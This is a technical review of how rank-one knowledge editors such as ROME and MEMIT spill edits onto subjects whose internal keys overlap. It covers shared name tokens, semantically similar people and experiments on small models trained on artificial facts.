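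An ending such as "-ovsky" is a clue that someone is Russian or has Slavic ancestors, so meaning and spelling aren't entirely separate. A model could learn that association for the token alone. Even then, the keys would be alike because of the ending, which a Russian whose surname ends differently would not share.

### Why the match is exact in GPT-J but not in GPT-2

The designs of the two models explain the difference. In GPT-2, each layer runs attention first and the feed-forward part second, as the formula in *VISIT* (2023) shows. GPT-J runs the two side by side on the same input, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes. If $x$ is the vector at the last token when it enters the layer, $N$ the rescaling to a standard length, $W_{\text{in}}$ the first feed-forward matrix and $f$ the non-linear function, the keys are

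$$k_{\text{GPT-2}} = f\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(x + \text{attention})\big), \qquad k_{\text{GPT-J}} = f\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(x)\big).$$

In GPT-J's first layer, $x$ contains nothing from the earlier tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) notes that the first feed-forward layer in Pythia, which also runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, likewise depends only on the current token. The token's position doesn't affect $x$ either, because GPT-J uses rotary position embeddings. *CodeFuse-13B* (2023), which describes a model with the same design, explains that these act within attention, whereas GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token at the start. Two names with the same last token must therefore have exactly the same key in GPT-J's first layer, whatever precedes that token.

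An edit to Mayakovsky in that layer would therefore be an edit to the last token of his name. It would apply in full to Bukovsky and everyone else whose name ends in that token. An edit to Windows 8.1 would likewise affect version 3.1 of any program.

GPT-2's first-layer keys contain some context. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found first-layer attention heads whose weights link "yo" to a preceding "Tok", "Obama" to "Barack" and "Einstein" to "Albert". So keys for the same last token can differ a little, and keys for different last tokens can be similar if the surrounding words match. That would explain why Internet Explorer 5 and 6 overlap so much in GPT-2 and hardly at all in GPT-J. The overlap in GPT-2 may come from the tokens for "Internet Explorer" that both names contain, rather than from their meaning.

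### Later layers, where editors usually write

ROME and MEMIT normally edit layers after the first. Counting from zero, ROME changes layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, and MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. By then, several layers of attention could have carried information from the rest of the name to its last token. Since both men are called Vladimir, only the beginning of the surname distinguishes them.

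Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied almost the same situation with ordinary words. They took English words that the tokeniser keeps whole and split them in two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They compared the vector at the last piece, near the top of the model, with the vector for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po-or" but only 0.48 for "err-or", which has the same last piece.

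To find where information from the start of a word reaches its last piece, they copied internal vectors from successful splits into failed ones across 6,409 pairs. Copying from the first layer had no effect, because the vector at the last piece still reflected only that piece. Copying the attention output of the second layer moved the result 53 per cent of the way towards the other word. The feed-forward part then combined this signal with the last piece. Across twelve models, the process took one to five layers in those with rotary positions and five to ten in those with learned positions.

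If names behave like these words, GPT-2 XL should have combined the surname's tokens well before layer 17. GPT-J uses rotary position embeddings, so it may still be combining them in the first layers that MEMIT changes. This process can also fail, as when Llama 2 treated the last piece of "advance-d" as the start of a new word and predicted continuations such as "raft". The last token of a rare surname might dominate in the same way, although Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token.

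Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a related change in actual CounterFact subjects. They trained linear probes to recover the current token and its predecessors from the internal vectors of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a subject, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token, while other tokens showed no such drop. By the middle layers, the model seems to have replaced much of the spelling with information about the person or thing named. Some of the spelling information may remain, since a linear probe can also fail when the model stores that information in a different form.

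Spelling still seems to have some influence at the layers that MEMIT edits. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) links how well MEMIT's edits carry over between English and Catalan to how the tokeniser splits the subject's name in each language. But this evidence is about one subject whose name is spelled two ways, not two people whose surnames end alike.

Subjects can also overlap in later layers when their names are not spelled alike, as *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) found for Michael Jordan and a text about Kobe Bryant. Hu and colleagues also note that other facts are entangled in other layers, but they name the pairs only for the first layer, so the overlap between the two Vladimirs in the layers MEMIT would edit is unknown.

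### Overlap by layer and model size

To compare whole layers, Hu and colleagues used *kurtosis*, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. For overlaps $p$ with mean $\bar p$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(p-\bar p)^4\big]}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\big[(p-\bar p)^2\big]\big)^2}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while one with a tall peak near zero and a few distant values has a much higher kurtosis. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size. Within a model, it was higher in early layers than in later ones. Hu and colleagues take high kurtosis to mean weak overlap. They explain that larger models have room to store facts at nearly right angles to each other, while later layers handle rarer features of meaning and must fit more of them into the same space.

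However, kurtosis does not reliably indicate how much an edit will bleed. Doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged, and a few pairs with identical keys raise it. Suppose that 14 of the 16,256 values are 1, as in GPT-J's first layer, and that the others follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The kurtosis is then about 540. Removing those 14 values lowers it to 3, even though there is then less overlap. High kurtosis in early layers would be expected if a few names share their last token and the rest have little in common, and it does not mean that an edit there is safe.

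In the lists of the largest overlaps, the twentieth-largest value in the first layer falls from 0.61 in GPT-2 Small to 0.53 in Medium and 0.35 in Large. Most of this decline comes from pairs with different last tokens, such as the Nokia phones. The overlap between the two Vladimirs hardly changes, and the overlap between Ulyanov and Nekrasov rises from 0.74 to 0.90. Increasing model size from about 120 million to 770 million parameters therefore did little to reduce the overlap between names that end alike.

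GPT-J, with six billion parameters, has a twentieth value of only 0.07, and Hu and colleagues include it in the trend towards less overlap in bigger models. But its first-layer keys contain no context, so a similar beginning can't make two names' keys overlap, whatever the model's size. The comparisons within a model family avoid this problem but stop at 13 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the trend continues in much larger models.

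### What happens after an actual edit

No published experiment appears to have edited a fact about one person and then tested facts about others who share only a surname or its ending. Hu and colleagues ran one editing test, which applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J. The model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them, but the test did not separate facts with high overlap from the rest.

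In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) related the similarity between subjects to the effects of edits. They compared the vectors of two subjects at the last token, about a third of the way up the model, where editing methods usually make their changes. For 1,000 pairs in each of three models, they then edited one fact and measured how much the log-probability of the other fact's original answer changed. The rank correlation between similarity and this change was between 0.70 and 0.85 across five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects rather than sampling them at random, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Similarity in these layers seems to matter, but the correlation doesn't show whether that similarity came from the subjects' names or from their meaning.

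Two of the paper's individual examples happen to pair subjects with the same last word. In GPT-2 XL, an edit changed the official language of the Italian Republic from Italian to French. The log-probability of "Dutch" as the language of the Dutch Republic moved by 2.12, and the similarity between the two subjects was 0.93. In Llama 3, an edit changed the sport of Queen's Park F.C. from football to basketball. The log-probability of "Dublin" as the headquarters of St Patrick's Athletic F.C. moved by 1.17, and the similarity was 0.87.

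Baser and colleagues present both as cases of minimal change despite high similarity. But with natural logarithms, a shift of 2.12 multiplies or divides a probability by about eight, and a shift of 1.17 by about three. The edits may have changed the probabilities of these answers without replacing the answers themselves. The examples also don't isolate the effect of the names, because two republics or two football clubs are also the same kind of thing. To separate these effects, an experimenter could edit Mayakovsky's native language and then ask about Russians whose surnames end differently and non-Russians whose surnames end in the same token.

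Two edits to the same subject have nearly identical keys and can interfere with each other. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, used MEMIT to make two edits in GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that success dropped sharply once a batch contained two edits to one subject and fell below 50 per cent with ten, while batches with different subjects showed almost no such drop.

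The MEMIT formula predicts a collision of this kind. If two edits with the same key $k$ call for the changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ in one layer, the layer's output for that key changes by

$$\frac{a}{1+2a}\,(r_1 + r_2), \qquad a = k^T C_0^{-1} k.$$

Each fact receives at most half of its own change, plus an equal share of the other fact's change. Separate edits to the two Vladimirs would interfere with each other in the same way in the first layer of GPT-J, but in the layers that MEMIT normally changes, they would interfere only to the extent that the two keys were still alike.

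## Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant: similar people with different names

The keys of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky overlap in the first layer mainly because their surnames have similar endings. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant share no part of their names, but both were basketball stars, so any overlap between their keys would probably come from what the model has learned about them. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Jianhao Yan and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in Llama 2 7B. They examined the keys in layer 5, where ROME edits that model, so their results are more relevant to real edits than first-layer overlaps are.

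### A search through 80 million tokens

Yan and colleagues compared the keys of CounterFact subjects with the key at each of about 80 million tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded matches in which the text up to that point contained the subject's own token, then kept the ten closest for each subject. They measured closeness by $k_e^T C^{-1} k_j$, the numerator of the key overlap $p$.

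The table shows the closest match for five subjects. Each key comes from the end of the passage and can depend on all the text before it.

| Subject | Closest passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | "reach 10,000 career assists. Kobe" | 3,898.8 |
| Emmitt Smith | "for the NL lead with Randy Johnson, Kevin Millwood, Tom Glavine" | 8,469.9 |
| Pasquale Di Sabatino | "archbishop of Albi Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo" | 2,190.6 |
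| East China Normal University | "Located southwest of Gongyi city in Gongxian County" | 6,798.2 |
| BMW Z3 | "her lead over Röhrl shrank to 18 minutes. The Toyota Celica" | 3,570.2 |

Some of these pairs are less alike than Jordan and Bryant. Emmitt Smith played American football, while Tom Glavine was a baseball pitcher. Di Sabatino, a racing driver, and Caracciolo, a cardinal, have little in common except being Italian. Another pair is a university in Shanghai and a county in central China. Yan and colleagues suggest that the matches reflect distributional semantics, the tendency of related words to occur in similar texts, which would also explain the less similar pairs.

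The Jordan match is also limited to a passage that stops at "Kobe", before the model has read "Bryant", and that mentions career assists just before the name. In a question such as "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?", the key at the end of the name comes from "Bryant", and no basketball statistics precede it, so it may be closer to Jordan's key or further away.

The scores are hard to interpret without the denominator of $p$, which is the subject's similarity to itself. A rough scale is available if $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text. The average similarity of a key to itself is then

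$$\operatorname{mean}(k^T C^{-1} k) = \operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C) = 11{,}008,$$

the number of entries in a Llama 2 7B key. If Jordan's key were average in this respect, "Kobe" would receive about 0.35 of an edit to Jordan, and "Glavine" would receive about 0.77 of an edit to Smith. The keys of names could be well above or below the average, so the true fractions may be quite different.

Yan and colleagues report that a large portion of the matches scored above 2,500, or about 0.23 on the same rough scale. The closest of 80 million candidates will always look fairly close, so the search doesn't measure how common such overlaps are. It does show that they exist in the layer that ROME edits, even between names that share no tokens.

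### A lower and an upper bound on overlap

A weaker edit would spread less to Bryant, but it might also fail when a user refers to the edited subject by another name, such as "the Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia".

Yan and colleagues reason that because a model stores far more facts than a key has entries, any key is a weighted mixture of stored keys, and the layer returns the same mixture of their values. In their account, an edit leaves the old key-value pairs in place and adds a new value that has to outweigh the old ones. They compare this to a newcomer in a group discussion who must speak loudly enough for the furthest members to hear, so that people in nearby groups may hear too.

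The two requirements are easier to see in terms of logits. Suppose that the full edit moves the gap between the old and new answers by $G$ logits in favour of the new one. The old answer leads by $a$ before the edit, and we want the new answer to lead by $b$ afterwards. For some other subject, the true answer leads the edited answer by $c$. If $p_s$ is the overlap for a paraphrase of the edited subject and $p_n$ the overlap for the other subject, the requirements are

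$$p_s > \frac{a+b}{G}, \qquad p_n < \frac{c}{G}.$$

The first has to hold for every paraphrase and the second for every other subject. (The paper prints the second condition with the two answers in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because it would then limit only changes that favour the true answer.)

The lower bound is high when the model was confident of the old answer, when we want it to be very confident of the new one, or when the edit is small. The upper bound is low when the model was unsure about the other subject or when the edit is large. Increasing $G$ lowers both bounds, so the edit is more likely to work on paraphrases but also to change answers about other people.

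For example, let $a$ and $c$ both be 3, and let $b$ be 2.3, a lead that corresponds to a probability of roughly 90 per cent. If the weakest paraphrase has an overlap of 0.5, the edit must move the gap by at least 10.6 logits, and other subjects keep their answers as long as their overlap is below 0.28. If the weakest paraphrase has an overlap of only 0.1, the edit must move the gap by 53 logits, and the limit for other subjects falls to 0.057. Dividing one condition by the other removes $G$ altogether:

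$$\frac{p_n}{p_s} < \frac{c}{a+b}.$$

In this example, every other subject's overlap must be less than 57 per cent of the weakest paraphrase's, however strong the edit is.

These formulas treat the later layers as linear, which is only roughly true. Yan and colleagues also assume that the edited layer affects the answer through a single attention layer. Their bounds are therefore more useful for showing the direction of the trade-off than for predicting when a particular answer will change.

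ROME computes a value that works at the subject's own key and doesn't enlarge it to cover paraphrases, so the edit usually fails on a paraphrase whose key overlaps only weakly with the subject's. But Yan and colleagues found that the values ROME writes into Llama 2 are much longer vectors than the ones they replace, so even a small overlap can cause a sizeable change.

### Rephrased names, shuffled names and long contexts

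To test how much a subject's key changes when the subject is rephrased, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write ten rephrasings of each subject. They measured the similarity between each rephrasing's key and the original key, divided by the original key's similarity to itself. Some rephrasings were close to the original, but a substantial share had a similarity near zero, no higher than for keys chosen at random, and a few had a negative similarity. Even a large edit can't work on a rephrasing with zero similarity, and a negative similarity means the edit pushes the model away from the new answer.

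A two-dimensional plot of the keys for Slovenia showed that unrelated text before the name moved the key slightly, while changing the order of the tokens, as in "ia Sloven", moved it a long way. Such a plot discards most of the information in a vector of 11,008 numbers, but actual edits showed the same pattern. ROME's edits to Llama 2 succeeded on all the original prompts, 89.8 per cent of those with a long context in front, 62.6 per cent of those with a rephrased subject and 13.7 per cent of those with shuffled names.

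The low figure for shuffled names is not clearly a fault. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, "ia Sloven" is not a name for anything, so a user has little reason to want the edit to apply to it. Rephrased names are the more serious problem. If "the Republic of Slovenia" had an overlap of 0.1 with the edited key and Croatia had one of 0.35, no edit could satisfy both requirements in the example above, because any edit strong enough to change the answer for "the Republic of Slovenia" would also change it for Croatia.

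Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's own keys can't make edits both robust and specific. This must be right for some subjects, but they don't show how often the same subject has both a distant paraphrase and a close stranger. They also didn't divide the scores for strangers by the denominator they used for paraphrases, so the two distributions can't be compared directly.

The conclusion also depends on how the editor computes its update. With ROME, $p$ alone determines how much of the change another subject receives. An editor that is given a subject to protect can require the layer's output for that subject to stay the same. A bound in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implies that this restricts the edit. If the cosine between the two subjects' keys is $d$ and the size of the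 weight change is limited, the largest possible change for the edited subject is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-d^2}$. That leaves 44 per cent at a cosine of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. So an editor can separate two similar subjects unless their keys point in exactly the same or opposite directions, but it needs a much larger weight change as the keys get closer.

### An adapter that replaces the key

Yan and colleagues' own remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), changes the keys instead. They insert a small trained network, an *adapter*, between the key and the matrix that ROME edits. It computes

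$$\hat{k} = g(k)\,f(k) + k,$$

where $f$ proposes a correction to the key and $g$ is a gate that produces one number for each token. If the gate's output is below a threshold, the key passes through unchanged. Training takes ten steps for each adapter and pulls the keys of the subject's paraphrases towards the key used for the edit. During training, the adapter could raise its score simply by making keys longer, so the researchers had to fix their length.

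Each test edited one CounterFact fact that the model already knew. The table gives percentages without and with the adapter. The rephrasings were not in the adapter's training data, and a related fact counts as intact if the edit did not change it. EMMET is a version of ROME that makes edits in batches.

| Model | Editor | Success on new rephrasings | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
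| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 82.4 → 89.2 | 89.2 → 85.5 |
| Mistral 7B | EMMET | 73.5 → 90.2 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | MEMIT | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

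On Llama 2, the adapter made edits considerably more robust, while results on related facts worsened by less than two points. On Qwen2 with EMMET, it raised the share of related facts that the edit disturbed from 7.5 to 23.6 per cent. Yan and colleagues describe the loss of locality as minor, which fits Llama 2 much better than Qwen2.

On zsRE, where the unrelated question is drawn at random, the adapter made no difference to locality in Llama 2 or Mistral, but lowered it by 1 to 6 points in Qwen2. The extra damage seems to affect mainly subjects that resemble the edited one, as we would expect if the gate sometimes opens for them as it does for paraphrases. A higher threshold protects these subjects better, but if it is too high, the edit stops working on real paraphrases, so the researchers chose 0.9 as a compromise. The gate still can't separate two subjects whose keys are the same, because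 it uses only the model's own key.

The 66.4-point gain in the paper's abstract matches the result for EMMET on Llama 2 with shuffled names that the adapter had seen in training. The gains on new rephrasings, between 7 and 22 points, are a better measure of what a user would notice.

Another approach, *SUIT*, removes from the edited subject's key the features that most subjects share. It computes keys for 10,000 subjects, finds the directions that account for most of their combined size, and subtracts those directions from the key before editing. This should remove features such as being a proper noun. It will probably do less to separate Jordan from Bryant, because few of the 10,000 subjects are basketball players, so directions specific to basketball are likely to remain in the key.

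### Whether an edit to Jordan changes answers about Bryant

Yan and colleagues didn't test whether editing a fact about Jordan changes the model's answer about Bryant. They write that an edit to a subject would inevitably affect the output for the close passages they found. The edited layer's output would change, but the model would still call Bryant a basketball player if that answer scored far enough above the alternatives before the edit.

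In the locality test, ROME left 96.1 per cent of related facts in Llama 2 intact after a single edit, so most of the similar subjects tested were unaffected. But CounterFact selects these subjects because they share the edited fact's relation and true answer. It may therefore omit the unrelated subjects whose keys are closest to the edited subject's, which leaves open whether the edit changes answers about them.

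Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tried to get around the limits of such lists by adding random noise to the token vectors of CounterFact prompts instead of testing other named subjects. They then compared the model's final internal vector before and after editing. In GPT-2 XL edited with AlphaEdit, the average cosine similarity was 0.68, although the neighbourhood score fell only from 78.7 to 70.1 per cent. The edits clearly affected more than the listed neighbours. However, Michael Jordan's vectors may still represent him after a little noise is added, in which case the model's answer should change, and with a lot of noise they may not represent anyone.

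Huang and colleagues tested five editors on GPT-J and found that facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. But many of those facts were about the edited subject itself, and the researchers describe the pattern as correlational. Baser and colleagues found a more relevant correlation, between the similarity of two subjects and the effect of an edit. They also warn that tests built around the edited subject often miss such effects. Editing Jordan's sport would therefore probably shift the model's probabilities for Bryant's sport, but nobody has shown that it would make the model give the wrong sport for Bryant.

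## Models trained on artificial facts

In a pretrained model, it is hard to tell why editing a fact about Michael Jordan would change answers about Kobe Bryant, because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned about either man. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on made-up facts. They know every fact the model was taught, can check all of them after an edit, and can choose what the names and relations have in common. In one such experiment, almost every edit left facts about other subjects intact, but in another, a single edit could wipe out most of the facts the model had learned.

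### Random graphs with one-token names

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, invented 200 entities and 50 relations and linked them at random into two graphs, where each link is a fact. In the *uniform* graph (an Erdős–Rényi graph), every link was equally likely, so most entities have a similar number of links. In the *hub* graph (a Barabási–Albert graph), a few entities have many links and most have few, which is closer to real knowledge.

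Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names, each a single token. Each fact was written as a three-token sentence of subject, relation and object, so it had 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible wordings. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on 20 per cent of the sentences. The models completed at least 99 per cent of all the sentences correctly, so they had learned which names meant the same thing, not just memorised the training text.

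The researchers then used ROME to change one fact at a time in the first feed-forward layer, where causal tracing had shown the largest effect. The new answer was always an extra entity added for this purpose. It became the model's top answer for 95 to 100 per cent of the edited facts.

They checked facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject (the neighbours), and facts with the same subject but a different relation. For each group, they calculated a *score*, which works like the neighbourhood score, and a *match*, the share of facts whose original answer the model still ranked first.

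The table shows the match as a percentage and the average size of the push, which is how far the edit moved the layer's output for facts in each group.

| Graph and layers | Match, same relation | Match, same subject | Push, same relation | Push, same subject | Ratio of pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 | 99.96 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, 12 | 99.75 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 0.63 |
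| Uniform, 24 | 99.05 | 35.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.77 |
| Hub, 6 | 99.86 | 47.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 0.48 |
| Hub, 12 | 99.93 | 24.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.66 |
| Hub, 24 | 99.80 | 16.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 0.80 |

The neighbours' score was 100 per cent in all six models, so the edited answer essentially never spread to another subject. Almost all the damage was to the edited subject's own facts.

This probably also explains why editing popular subjects, those with more links, lowered accuracy more in the hub graph (the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.94). These subjects have more facts of their own to lose, so the correlation doesn't show that edits to them spread further. The total losses may also be small. In an earlier study that used the same set-up to delete facts, *The Curse of Popularity* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2024), a deletion lowered accuracy over all facts by less than 0.1 percentage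 points on average and 1.13 points at worst, although the paper called the side effects catastrophic.

### Why a large push left the answers unchanged

By the key-overlap formula, the size of the push for a subject with overlap $p_j$ is $|p_j|\,\lVert v_e - Wk_e\rVert$. In these models, the subject is the first token of the prompt, so attention has nothing else to draw on there. All facts about a subject under one name therefore have the same key at that token, with an overlap of 1. If the researchers measured the push at the subject's token, which they don't specify, the last column of the table roughly gives the average key overlap between the edited subject and the others. (Other names for the edited subject could make it less exact.)

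Takahashi and colleagues attribute the greater damage in same-subject facts to the larger push on them. That is plausible for the six-layer model trained on the uniform graph, where the push was five times as large. But in the 24-layer model trained on the hub graph, the push on neighbours was 80 per cent as large as the push on same-subject facts, yet neighbours kept 99.8 per cent of their answers and same-subject facts kept only 16.5 per cent. If only the size of the push mattered, most facts would have to withstand 80 per cent of the push but not all of it, which is hard to believe.

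Correct answers probably survived partly because they scored far above the alternatives. The researchers had trained the models to near-perfect accuracy on a small set of facts, so an edit could shift the scores without changing the top answer. But this doesn't explain why facts about the same subject fared so much worse.

The difference more likely comes from what the push contains, which is the new value minus the old one. For the edited subject, adding the push replaces the layer's old output with the new value. Another subject's output becomes $Wk_j + p_j(v_e - Wk_e)$, which keeps its own contribution, $Wk_j$, in full and adds an unrelated term. Later layers may be able to ignore that term, but they can't recover the edited subject's old output once it has been removed.

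The results for same-subject facts fit this account. In the 12-layer model trained on the uniform graph, the original answer remained more probable than the edited one for 89.8 per cent of these facts, but it was still the most probable answer overall for only 39.6 per cent. For about half of the facts, a third answer became the most probable. The edit mostly damaged the model's information about the subject rather than spreading the new answer to the subject's other relations.

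The neighbours were also easier to protect than those in CounterFact. Most had a different true answer from the edited subject, as Big Ben does from the Eiffel Tower, so making the old answer less likely did not hurt accuracy on them. No fact in the graph had the new answer, so before the edit it was probably much less likely than the neighbours' true answers. An edit that replaced one familiar answer with another might have affected the neighbours more.

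### Entities arranged in rings

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) bases its artificial facts on three rings, each containing the same 2,048 entities in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations link every entity to those one, two, three or four steps away in either direction, which gives 24 relations in all. Each entity and relation is again a single token.

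The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts. It recalled between 93.7 and 99.4 per cent of them, depending on the ring. It did almost as well on withheld facts that followed from others, such as the reverse of a known step. When the researchers plotted the model's internal vectors for a relation, the entities lay in a ring in the right order, so the model had evidently learned the arrangement as well as the separate facts.

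The researchers then used ROME to insert false answers one, two, three or four steps from the true one, with 25 edits for each distance. To measure how much an edit distorted the arrangement, they computed

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F},$$

where $D_\varnothing$ is a table of the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before the edit and $D_*$ is the same table afterwards. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is zero if no distance changes.

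The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points after a single edit. "Same ring" means facts in the ring that contains the edited fact, and "other ring" means facts in a ring that the editor did not change and was not set to protect. The values of $R$ are for the other ring.

| Steps from the true answer | ROME, same ring | ROME, other ring | ROME, $R$ | MEMIT, other ring | MEMIT, $R$ |
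|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 21.9 | 51.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 26.5 | 64.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 28.7 | 70.3 | 7.7 |

With ROME, changing one answer by two steps made the model lose about two thirds of the facts it had learned. Nishi and colleagues call this *representation shattering*. The losses were about the same in both rings, so sharing a relation with the edited fact made little difference. Edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average. AlphaEdit did less damage, but a four-step edit still lowered accuracy in the other ring by 66 points.

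Key overlap suggests how one edit could distort the whole arrangement. In the edited layer, the difference between the outputs for entities $i$ and $j$ changes by

$$(p_i - p_j)(v_e - Wk_e).$$

The ring bends because entities overlap with the edited one by different amounts, so some receive more of the edit than others. If the overlaps were all equal, the entities would move together and the ring would keep its shape. The distortion also grows with the length of $v_e - Wk_e$. Moving an answer to the next position on the ring probably needs only a small change, while moving it further needs a larger one, and every other entity receives a share of that change according to its overlap.

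The jump between one step and two looks like a threshold. Because every entity has an equivalent place in the ring, their correct answers may lead the alternatives by similar margins, so a change large enough to overturn one answer could overturn most of them.

$R$ is a less reliable guide to the damage than the ROME results suggest. Among edits that corrected mistakes, it explained about 90 per cent of the variation in accuracy loss. But for four-step edits, $R$ was nearly four times as large with ROME as with MEMIT, while the loss of accuracy was only about eight points greater. Between three steps and four, MEMIT's $R$ fell while its damage increased. $R$ also rises if all distances grow by the same factor, even though the ring keeps its shape. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a high value of its own distortion measure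 indicates a risk but doesn't by itself mean that the model's behaviour will fail.

### Checks on pretrained models

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B and in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer. Both models represent the months of the year in a ring. The researchers used MEMIT to change the models' answers about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, making them one, two or three months too early. In both models, the ring became more distorted as the error grew. Llama's score on a general reasoning test also gradually declined.

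However, the 36 edits covered three questions about each of the twelve months, so every month was an edited subject. The experiment shows that larger changes do more damage, but not that these changes spread to unedited subjects.

They also tested GPT-2 XL, using ROME to move each of the five largest cities in five European countries to another country, one city at a time. When they moved Paris to Spain or to the United Kingdom, the vectors for all the cities and countries drew closer together. The distortion was greater for the United Kingdom, which was further from France in the model's internal arrangement. Over the 25 cities, $R$ was on average 15 per cent higher when a city was moved to the furthest country than when it was moved to the nearest.

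This is a small effect compared with the artificial model, where going from one step to two multiplied $R$ by twelve. The researchers didn't report whether the model now gave wrong countries for the other cities. On CounterFact, a single ROME edit lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score by less than three points, so a collapse like the one in the artificial model can't be typical of pretrained models. The finding has still influenced editor design. *ManiEdit* (2026), a method for inserting longer texts, builds on it and is designed to preserve the arrangement of the model's internal vectors.

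### Why the two experiments disagree

The size of the models' vectors relative to the number of entities is probably a large part of the explanation. Nishi and colleagues' model represents each token with 24 numbers and has to distinguish 2,048 entities. GPT-2 models normally use at least 768 numbers per token, and Takahashi and colleagues had only 200 entities, or 1,000 names. When the vectors for different answers are close together, a small change can switch the model from one answer to another. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect: a feed-forward layer needs more parameters to store the same number of facts when the vectors for the possible answers are harder to tell apart.

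Knowing one fact in a random graph does little to help predict the next, so the model has to store them more or less separately. In a ring, however, an entity's position determines its answers to all eight relations, so an edit that moves the entity to the wrong place can make all of those answers wrong at once.

The prompts also differed. Takahashi and colleagues used two tokens, the subject and the relation, while Nishi and colleagues put a random sequence of other facts before the subject and relation. The edited matrix acts on every token, so a longer prompt has more places where the edit can disturb the result. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, for example by training the 24-number model on a random graph, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

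*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) provides some evidence that the side effects of an edit depend on where the fact is stored. Niu trained small models on artificial facts and gave some of them a separate memory made up of many small networks, called experts. Each fact came mainly from one expert, so Niu could edit it there. In the model that reread this memory several times, an edit changed about 0.1 per cent of answers to randomly chosen unrelated questions and about 1.5 per cent in a separate set of unrelated facts. It changed between 5 and 50 per cent of answers about facts that used the same expert as the edited one, so a low average over all facts can hide large changes to a few. The overlap between the model's internal vectors for two facts that shared an expert predicted how much one would change when Niu edited the other.

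### What one-token names and tiny models leave untested

Each name in the first two experiments is a single token, so two subjects cannot have names with the same ending, like Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. The model also does not have to combine several tokens into one name, which pretrained models do in their early layers.

The random graphs also have no pair like Jordan and Bryant, because their entities don't belong to kinds such as basketball players. Two entities can be similar only if they happen to share links. Adjacent entities on the rings are similar in a sense, but Nishi and colleagues report averages for whole rings, which don't show whether the edit harmed answers about nearby entities more than answers about distant ones.

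Model size also matters, and increasing it probably has opposing effects. A large model has more capacity, which should reduce overlap between facts, but it also stores many facts only weakly, and a small change is enough to alter those. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only GPT-2-style models, one editor and single-token names.

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, used longer names of two tokens each. They trained a 31-million-parameter version of Pythia on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, with six relations per subject. They used separate tokens for subjects, relations and objects, and left deliberate reuse of tokens to future work. But subjects' names must still share tokens. Each token is a four-digit number, so there are at most 10,000, and each second token must end at least twelve names on average.

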